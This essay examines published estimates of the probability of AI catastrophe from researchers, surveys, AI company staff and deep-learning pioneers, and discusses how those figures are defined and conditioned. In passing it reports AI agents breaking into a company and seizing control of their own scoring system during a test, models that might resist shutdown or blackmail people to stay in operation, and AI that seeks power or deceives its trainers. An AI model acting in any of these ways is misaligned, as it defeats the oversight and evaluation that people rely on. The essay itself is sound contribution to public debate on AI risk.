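The blogger Bentham's Bulldog complains in *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat their conclusion as about as obvious as a human losing at chess to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. His own estimate of the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone is 2.6%. A reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, objects that their book argues that the conclusion is true, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. It adds that Bentham's Bulldog warns against extreme confidence in either direction but is himself far more confident than the average expert.

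The reply is probably right about what the book argues. But it gives little support for the 95% figure, because an argument that present methods will fail doesn't show whether a reader should be 60% or 95% sure that the argument is sound.

### Christiano's separate probabilities

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and that made ChatGPT possible. In 2023 he told the Bankless podcast that he saw a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and overall perhaps a "50/50" chance of doom, as Futurism's *AI Caramba* reported. That April he published a list of separate probabilities, because people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast. The list overlaps, but his figures can be rearranged into four outcomes that don't:

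| Outcome within about ten years of powerful AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die, for example in a war | 9% |
| Neither, but humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total: irreversibly bad future | 46% |

Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The first two rows add up to his 22% probability of takeover, and the first and third add up to his 20% probability that most people die. More than half of the 46% therefore involves no mass death within the ten years. The last 15% covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. Many lists of p(doom) put Christiano at 50%, which is close to the 46% but more than twice his probability of takeover.

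He split the takeover figure into 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for systems that those AIs build. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend that anyone defer even to that. His answers also changed from day to day, and he might say 50%, then 66%, then 33%. He didn't know whether models would learn to deceive their trainers, or whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones.

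All of these figures allowed for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. In the discussion below the list, Christiano said that if no one tried to avoid takeover, the 15% would rise to about 50%. A commenter put the risk without effective intervention above 95%. Christiano thought this was a real disagreement, because no argument had persuaded him that takeover was a very strong default. He thought companies might solve the problem just because they wanted to make a good product.

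He gave another estimate in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. In the version that Christiano and Wiblin published, he defines takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots", with anyone who tried to stop them as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance of this would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He says he didn't base any of these numbers on a quantitative model or reference class.

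The coin flip is close to the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover, though the two conditions aren't identical. The larger change is in timing, as he now sees a high risk of takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports one of his reasons, a surge of AI results in mathematics that October which he thought surpassed the previous decade's progress. He fears the same could happen in AI research. Another reason is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test and took control of the system scoring them. His own organisation's research is a backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail, and BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous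 moment"* reports that he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes figures for a single year. Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. One can check these against the lectures. If superintelligence is the only route to takeover, and each rushed superintelligence is a coin flip, the risk at full speed is

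1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%

which agrees with "significantly more than 10%". Christiano doesn't present the calculation himself, and since the numbers come from one person's intuitions, their agreement shows only that he is consistent.

News reports soon left out the condition. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) compares the probability of takeover "in the coming years" to a coin toss without mentioning that Christiano's estimate assumed the fastest and easiest path. His overall estimate is lower, but he hasn't said by how much.

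### What a scenario adds

Kokotajlo gave his 70–80% estimate in April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Alexander about *AI 2027*, a scenario the two men wrote with others. In it, AI companies reach superintelligence before the end of the decade. The story splits in 2027 into one ending where the United States and China keep racing and AI kills everyone, and another where the leading developer slows down and people keep control of the AI.

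A scenario can't produce a probability by itself, because a story this detailed will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, whatever the true risk is. Writing one does force the authors to say what each group would do next and how long it would take, which can expose a step that makes no sense. Patel's two guests came away with very different numbers from the same project. Alexander gave about 20%, which he described as the lowest on the team, because he wasn't entirely convinced that alignment wouldn't happen by default. (One online summary of podcast transcripts credits both men with 20%.)

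The scenario probably affects Kokotajlo's figure mainly through its timing. Rodriguez, introducing a later interview with him, gives his median timeline as 2029, which leaves few years for alignment research or regulation. But early arrival can explain only part of his pessimism. Even if it were certain that powerful AI is feasible by 2070, the first of Carlsmith's premises, Kokotajlo's probabilities would multiply to 57% instead of 44%. His high figures for the later premises matter more. He is also unsure about the timing, and in January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2195.

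### Wide ranges and lower figures

Karnofsky's 10–90% is the range of views he found reasonable, not an estimate with a margin of error, and his own view could have been anywhere inside it. In August 2022 he wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover under 10% or over 90%. He was discussing a "nearcast", which asks what would happen if very powerful AI arrived soon, in a world much like the present one. In *success without dignity* he argues against Yudkowsky that humanity has a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grows.

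Leike gave the same range in July 2023, while he was leading alignment work at OpenAI. The range excludes Yudkowsky's position and that of people who see almost no risk, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would need to know where in the range he leans.

A commenter on Christiano's list expressed doubt another way, by reserving 33% for outcomes that fit none of his categories. Of the remaining 67%, he gave a tenth to catastrophic misuse and split the rest 60 to 40 between solving alignment first and AI taking over first. That makes about 24% for takeover, 7% for misuse and 36% for a good outcome. Takeover and misuse together give a p(doom) of 31%, but a reader who fears that most surprises would be bad could get above 60% from the same breakdown.

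Alexander (2026) has since explained part of his view in *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2034. He then estimates the gap between that date and a "point of no return", after which humans could not plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years, 50% that it is under ten, and 75% that it is under fifty. He calls these numbers a "hand-wavey" attempt to combine his other estimates. They concern only AI's capabilities, not whether it would use them to eliminate humans.

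MacAskill's estimate appears in secondary lists as 1–10% or 10–20%. In his own summary of his position, written in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he called the risk from AI takeover high "but not extremely high" and gave 1–40% as an example. He concludes that at such odds a total ban isn't the only hope, and he favours many measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow AI development. He counts power concentration as a separate existential risk, so his range doesn't cover everything he fears from AI.

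Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind over its contract with the US military, gives a P(doom) of 25% despite thinking that technical alignment research is going better than expected. Turner discussed this with Liron Shapira in the interview *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

A researcher can also give a high probability of takeover but a much lower one of extinction. Shlegeris gives a 35% chance of takeover within ten years, and mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction within 300 years. Together these estimates imply about a 9% chance that AI takes over in the next decade and humans go extinct as a result.

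### Two surveys of the community

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. Forty-four replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) for humanity doing too little technical safety research, and 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Neither question set a time limit. A future in which everyone lives comfortably but humanity misses most of its potential would count as a bad outcome.

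The result depended heavily on who replied. On the second question, the five people who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80%, while the 22 from other named organisations averaged 28%. Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at the main organisations would put a similar risk above 10%. On the first question, only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted his description gave a figure above 10%, and he reported that his prediction had been wrong.

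Another survey of the field at about the same time had 75 respondents and found a median of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI. That is surprisingly low next to Bensinger's 30%, because the survey included misuse and his question didn't. Part of the reason may be that only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. This can't be the whole explanation, since Bensinger's respondents from other named organisations had a median of 26%. Some of his respondents may also have given higher answers because they knew where he worked. The other survey's list of answers had many more options below 10% than above 90%, which may have lowered its median.

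The more recent survey comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers questioned attendees in February 2026, before the event, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people answered 70% or more. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher figures, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

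The question didn't mention AI. Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also disagreed about disempowerment. One excluded futures in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

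An invitation list like this selects for people who are worried about AI, even if everyone on it reasons well. Suppose that of 1,000 AI researchers, 700 put the risk at 2%, 200 at 10% and 100 at 50%. The median is 2% and the mean is 8.4%. Now suppose that people are more likely to make AI risk their career the more it worries them, so that 1% of the first group, 10% of the second and half of the third enter the field. The field then has 77 people, with a median estimate of 50% and a mean of 35%, although nobody has changed their mind. People who expect AGI to be far off are also less likely to join, which makes the field's timelines look shorter.

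The summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample was self-selected. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they had chosen attendees partly for sharing an outlook common in and around the effective altruism movement, and had then given them essays defending it. He guessed that this group represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Another commenter listed groups that worry about existential risk but have a different outlook, including MIRI and the campaigners for a pause in AI development. Inviting more MIRI staff, who gave by far the highest answers in 2021, would probably have raised the average, while inviting more academic researchers from outside the field might have lowered it.

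## What have the leaders and staff of AI companies said?

The leaders of AI companies have given fewer probability estimates than alignment researchers, and theirs are less precisely defined. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a remark that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* repeated a year later. The phrase covers extinction, but it could also cover a lasting dictatorship or a war that most people survive, and the estimate has no deadline. It is at the top of the 10–25% range that lists of p(doom) usually give for Amodei.

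Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has given figures from about 10% to 30% on different occasions. This range combines separate remarks, so it doesn't refer to a single event or deadline, and its width doesn't measure his uncertainty at any one time. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave 0–10% in July 2025.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the probability is above zero. Altman added in October 2025 that it was big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis had said in February 2024 that it was worth researching very carefully. These answers rule out very little. Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg gave a numerical range in 2011. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, was clearer about the event than Altman and Hassabis. He said in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, which NDTV reported, that there were still plausible scenarios in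 which AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet".

In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, and someone who put the risk at either 1% or 50% could have signed it.

Lex Fridman gave his own p(doom) as about 10% in his June 2025 interview with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to the transcript. People sometimes mistakenly attribute the figure to Pichai.

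### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's number

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His thread had more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

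Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. This claim is about his colleagues' beliefs and includes no probability. A colleague who saw a 1% chance could have agreed with it, and so could one who saw a 50% chance.

In later interviews he talked about timing, again without giving a percentage. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030* collects several of these remarks. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told *WIRED* that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

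Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied to Jacob Coxon's post less than an hour and a half later, according to timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that he "personally" put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, leading to superintelligence.

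Hubinger gave only a lower limit, "more than 10%", which would be true whether he thinks the probability is 11% or 60%.

News reports soon merged the two men's statements. The summary above The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes the 10% estimate to Anthropic, though the article itself correctly attributes it to Hubinger. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes it to several Anthropic researchers and replaces Hubinger's ten-year deadline with Coxon's, "this decade". If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, 10% by 2036 would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the wrong deadline more than doubles the estimate for that period.

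Other employees backed Coxon without giving a figure. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote that developers think AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. He thought AI could go badly in many ways, and that at the current pace humanity would be quite lucky to avoid them all.

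### The Palisade interviews

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, then published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimated at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he called that "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss.

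Most reports of Irving's remark left out a condition. In a post on X he gave the 50% as his estimate if someone builds superintelligence, and said that it reflected his personal uncertainty. Hubinger set no such condition, so the two men's views may be closer than they look. Someone who agreed with Irving, saw a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2036, and expected any extinction to follow quickly would put the risk by 2036 at

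0.2 × 50% = 10%

The table sets out what each person claimed. A dash means that the published remark doesn't include that detail.

| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | None | Everyone dies | End of the decade | — |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Everyone dies | September 2036 | None |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | None | Extinction or something similarly bad | "Next few years" | — |
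| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | None | AI goes badly for humanity | — | Development continues at the current pace |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | — | — |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | — | Someone builds superintelligence |

Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not a representative sample. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 so far. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic.

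The replies to Coxon have a similar bias, because an employee who thought the risk was 0.1% had little reason to say publicly that a former colleague was exaggerating, and his employer might have disapproved if he had. The posts and interviews establish that some well-informed employees hold these views, but not what share of their colleagues do.

### What Anthropic told investors

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires publishing a prospectus that describes the company's business and the risks to investors. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that a draft that leaked in September already said that advanced AI poses "existential risks to humanity" and devoted 80 of its 261 pages to risks.

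Anthropic filed the public version of its IPO filing on 26 October 2026. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse, copy or weaponise AI systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The warning includes no probability or date. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports more specific dangers, including that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that a model that helps to build its successor might pass on flaws that are hard to detect.

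The length of the list is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. Investors who lose money may sue over a risk the company left out, so Anthropic has a motive to mention extinction even if its lawyers consider it very unlikely, but not to say how likely it is.

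### Do the warnings advertise the product?

Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem more powerful. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*. The timing is consistent with this, since Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before an offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, about twice its previous valuation.

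The content of his post is harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and its head of alignment science was telling customers and investors that it had no plan for the central safety problem. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. Coxon had resigned, and he suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which would hurt any company trying to sell better ones. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would burn his shares for a 1% higher chance of survival. That would be a strange claim in an advertisement, though it is easy to make because nobody can take him up on it.

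Comparing the staff's figures with those of people who have no shares in the companies gives no sign that employees inflate the risk to promote their products. If they did, their figures should be higher than those of similar experts elsewhere. Hubinger and Nanda gave at least 10%, while the median answer at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security was 25%. The comparison is rough because the summit's question included permanent disempowerment and covered the period to 2100, and the respondents were selected for their concern.

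The Los Angeles Times notes that some cynics think the leading companies stress the danger to attract rules that keep new competitors out. The companies' behaviour doesn't show whether this is true. Amodei was among more than 1,000 people in the industry who called on the US government in July to support a coordinated slowdown. A slowdown would cost Anthropic sales of better models, but it could protect the company's lead over smaller rivals.

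Klainerman, a mathematician who doubts that superintelligence is near, finds it paradoxical that some of the most aggressive developers of AI signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The leaders of AI companies could sincerely believe their own warnings and still build AI, though many people conclude that they don't believe them. Suppose Amodei thinks catastrophe is 30% likely if Anthropic stays out of the race and 25% likely if it takes part. He would then have a reason to take part despite the 25% risk. Anthropic reasoned in much this way in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. It argued that a company pausing alone would leave the field to less cautious rivals.

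The weak point in this defence is the five-point reduction, which Anthropic has strong financial reasons to believe in. Irving told Reuters that companies could stop on their own, and that they overestimate how much the race is purely a coordination problem. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told Palisade's viewers that they should definitely distrust what she says, because the company pays her. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* calls this the most honest answer in the series.

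### Do executives understate the risk?

Coxon suspects that many executives and senior researchers understate their fears in public. He wrote that they choose their words in the press to "sound sensible" but express fear in private. Marks gave this some support when he said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

The public statements fit this in part. Altman and Hassabis give no number, and Mann's range only reaches the lower limit of Hubinger's. But Amodei's 25% is well above that limit, though it covers a broader event. He also gave that estimate to a journalist, which he is unlikely to have done if he wanted to hide his fears.

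Anthropic's official documents are milder than its staff's statements. In August 2026 the company assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models as low, though it said it was less confident of this than before. This doesn't contradict Hubinger, who cited the company's risk report himself, because the report covered existing models and his estimate covered the next ten years. A reader who saw only the report could still greatly underestimate the risk that Anthropic's staff expect.

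Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of understatement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read it closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz's own p(doom) is about 70%, so almost any prospectus that investors would accept might look too calm to him.

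Coxon's account of private fears is harder to assess. He worked at both companies, but he had joined Anthropic only that year. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) includes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon's thread doesn't name the executives or give their private estimates, so readers can't compare their public statements with what they told him.

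## What do the pioneers of deep learning say?

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. He also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. His estimates therefore get more attention than most, but several seem to contradict each other. He usually puts the risk at 10–20%. He has also said that he really thinks it is above 50%, that 10% within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", and that all such numbers are guesses.

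### Hinton's four answers

The first two figures come from a single answer Hinton gave in June 2024 to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. He said his own impression was that the existential risk was more than 50%, but he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. His all-things-considered view was 10–20%, which he gave as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the higher figure.

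The gap between them shows how far he defers to others. Suppose that his own figure is exactly 50% and that the people he listens to average 5%. To end up at 15%, he has to give his own judgement a weight of only about 22%:

0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% ≈ 15%

That is a lot of deference from someone who spent much of his career on an idea that most of his colleagues rejected.

Hinton's 10–20% estimate doesn't always refer to the same event. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reports it as the risk that AI eventually takes control, while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports it as the risk of human extinction within three decades. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a conference session, reports that he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years. Reporters may have introduced some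 of this variation. But if Hinton gives the same range for takeover and extinction, either he expects nearly every takeover to kill everyone or he isn't distinguishing between the two.

The estimate of 10% within a decade was originally Hubinger's. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about it in September 2026, he said that it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate to me", as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports. Calling it reasonable is a weaker commitment than offering an estimate of his own. The figure is compatible with his 10–20% over the next thirty years, but together they imply that at least half of the risk falls in the first ten. That fits his comments to the BBC about timing. He used to think that a catastrophe might come in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in 10 or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

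Hinton's probability estimate has changed much less than his timeline. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* reports that it went from about 10% in 2023 to 10–20% now. His shorter timeline leaves decades less to prepare, so one would expect a bigger increase unless he also became more hopeful about something else. More likely, he never based the probability on his timeline.

Axios quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who estimates the probability of AI catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess". He described his own estimate of 10–20% as a gut feeling in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. But he also told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, which is hard to reconcile with his view that such estimates are guesses.

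Hinton argues that AI systems will tend to preserve themselves and seek power because both help them achieve whatever goals they have. This gives him a reason to think that disaster is a natural outcome of building AI smarter than people. He can therefore reasonably reject 1%, even though he can't measure the argument's strength well enough to choose between 10% and 20%. Uncertainty alone wouldn't be enough to reject 1%. Nobody has a good method for estimating the chance that the next particle accelerator will destroy the Earth, yet most physicists would put it far below 1%.

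Hinton told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that he gives a number "to say this is a serious risk", and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. Axios similarly suggests that 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty. Either 10% or 20% would serve Hinton's purpose, but they are much less useful in a calculation, where using 20% instead of 10% would double the result.

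### Bengio's 20%

Bengio's estimate is easier to take apart, because he gave some of the inputs. In July 2023 he told Australia's ABC News that he got "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". ABC reported that he had used several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade and a more than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. These two alone give at least

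0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

so something else must have lowered the estimate, unless he was just rounding loosely.

Bengio's blog post *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published the month before he spoke to ABC, suggests the basis for his estimate. In it, he invited experts to put probabilities on four statements. The values in this table are illustrative, except the first, which matches what he told ABC.

| Statement | Probability |
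|---|---|
| A. Within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford | 50% |
| B. If so, someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal | 30% |
| C. If so, someone instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned | 30% |
| D. Even then, existing defences prevent a catastrophe | 20% |

His formula for the risk is

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

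The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, which is 51% here. A one-in-five chance that the defences hold is enough to bring the risk down to 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.8, or about 20%. If Bengio's "more than even" meant 80%, the defences would need a one-in-two chance of holding to give the same risk.

This is a reconstruction, because Bengio gave no values in the post and ABC didn't mention defences. Regulation could also explain the gap, since all four statements assume that society makes no relevant changes to its rules, whereas the 20% estimate may allow for some. Another weakness is that the formula treats deliberate misuse and accidental misalignment as independent. If the same carelessness leads to both, they will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one will be lower. With complete overlap, that chance would be 30% instead of 51%, and the final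 risk would be 12%.

Bengio's estimate also covers more than Hinton's. In the same post, he counts outcomes in which "human rights and democracy are severely hurt" as catastrophic, even if most people survive. So although his 20% falls in Hinton's usual range, Bengio could think extinction much less likely than Hinton does.

His later public warnings mostly leave the number out. In October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction or the destruction of democracies was unacceptable, according to Slashdot. He thought AI capable of causing either could arrive in five to ten years, but urged people to plan for three. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models which could evade human control were "on the horizon", and he has called the present course "Russian roulette with humanity". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence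 Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks and gives no percentage from him. (One bullet in six chambers would be about 17%, but he was probably not making an estimate.)

Bengio hasn't explained this, but his position gives him little reason to state a number. If a 1% risk is already too much, his recommendations are the same whether the risk is 5% or 20%, and a precise figure would only give critics something to argue about. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said the real question was how to reduce the risk, and that cutting it by a factor of ten would be worth doing. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and readers could easily mistake his personal estimate for one of its findings. But his argument depends on the risk being at least around 1%, so he can't avoid the question entirely. LeCun, who shared the prize with him, puts the risk below 0.01%.

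### Estimates from other professors

David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto who used to lead a safety team at Anthropic, put the probability of AI catastrophe at 85% in April 2025. "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper he co-wrote earlier that year, argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebellion. Companies, governments and culture now serve people partly because they depend on human labour and participation, and they might stop serving people once AI can replace both. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who also co-wrote the paper, gives 75%. The argument probably accounts for a large part of both estimates, because it doesn't require any AI system to deceive or attack anyone. If so, readers can infer little from either estimate about how likely the two professors think it is that everyone dies.

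Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave an estimate of 5–50% in an interview in October 2026. He is known for his work on quantum computing rather than deep learning, though he spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that the answer depends on the definition of doom, so his range is wide for a different reason than Leike's 10–90%. He was willing to count "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a "causal role", which could include a nuclear war that starts when an AI system misreads a radar signal. His estimate can therefore vary tenfold with the definition alone, which is more than the gap between Hinton's and Duvenaud's estimates.

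### Does building AI make someone a good judge of the risk?

Journalists often mention the pioneers' prizes when they present these estimates. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), the host introduced Hinton by saying that his position in the field makes people pay attention. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he says in a documentary released in 2026 that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it.

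Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, objects to Hinton's number. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton replied that Huang has a large financial interest in selling more chips. He does, but that doesn't answer the objection, and Hinton had already conceded most of it by calling the number a gut feeling. The objection applies equally to Huang, who puts the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0%, also without research to support it.

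Expertise in deep learning helps more with some of Bengio's four statements than with others. Whether developers can soon build superhuman AI is a question about machine learning, and so, in part, is whether such a system would be misaligned. But deliberate misuse depends on what criminals, armies and governments would do, and judging whether defences would hold takes knowledge of fields such as computer security and public health. Bengio wrote that answering all four takes expertise in several areas, "not just in AI". Hinton and Bengio have thought about the questions outside machine learning for years, but so have many people who aren't pioneers of deep learning.

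Even on the technical part, their record is mixed. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but five years later radiologists were still in demand. He and Bengio later made the opposite mistake with AI in general. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bengio expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, and in 2023 he changed this to 5 to 20. He deserves credit for changing his mind so quickly, but he had badly underestimated progress in a field that few people were better placed to forecast.

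Leading experts also disagree. Three of the five experts The Conversation consulted said AI poses no existential risk. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio asks how rational colleagues who share humanist values can disagree so strongly, and he calls for more humility. A Turing Award is not enough to make an estimate reliable, since Hinton and LeCun both have one and Hinton's estimate of 10% is a thousand times LeCun's 0.01%.

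When Hinton started out, most computer scientists thought it was nonsense that a network with random connections could learn anything complicated, and he was right. That is some evidence that he has good judgement about what these systems can become. It is weaker than it looks, because many scientists back unpopular ideas and we mostly hear from the few who turned out to be right. Hinton and Bengio are also warning people about their own life's work, which few scientists do lightly. But Harford points out that forecasts can bring attention and a reputation even when they don't come true.

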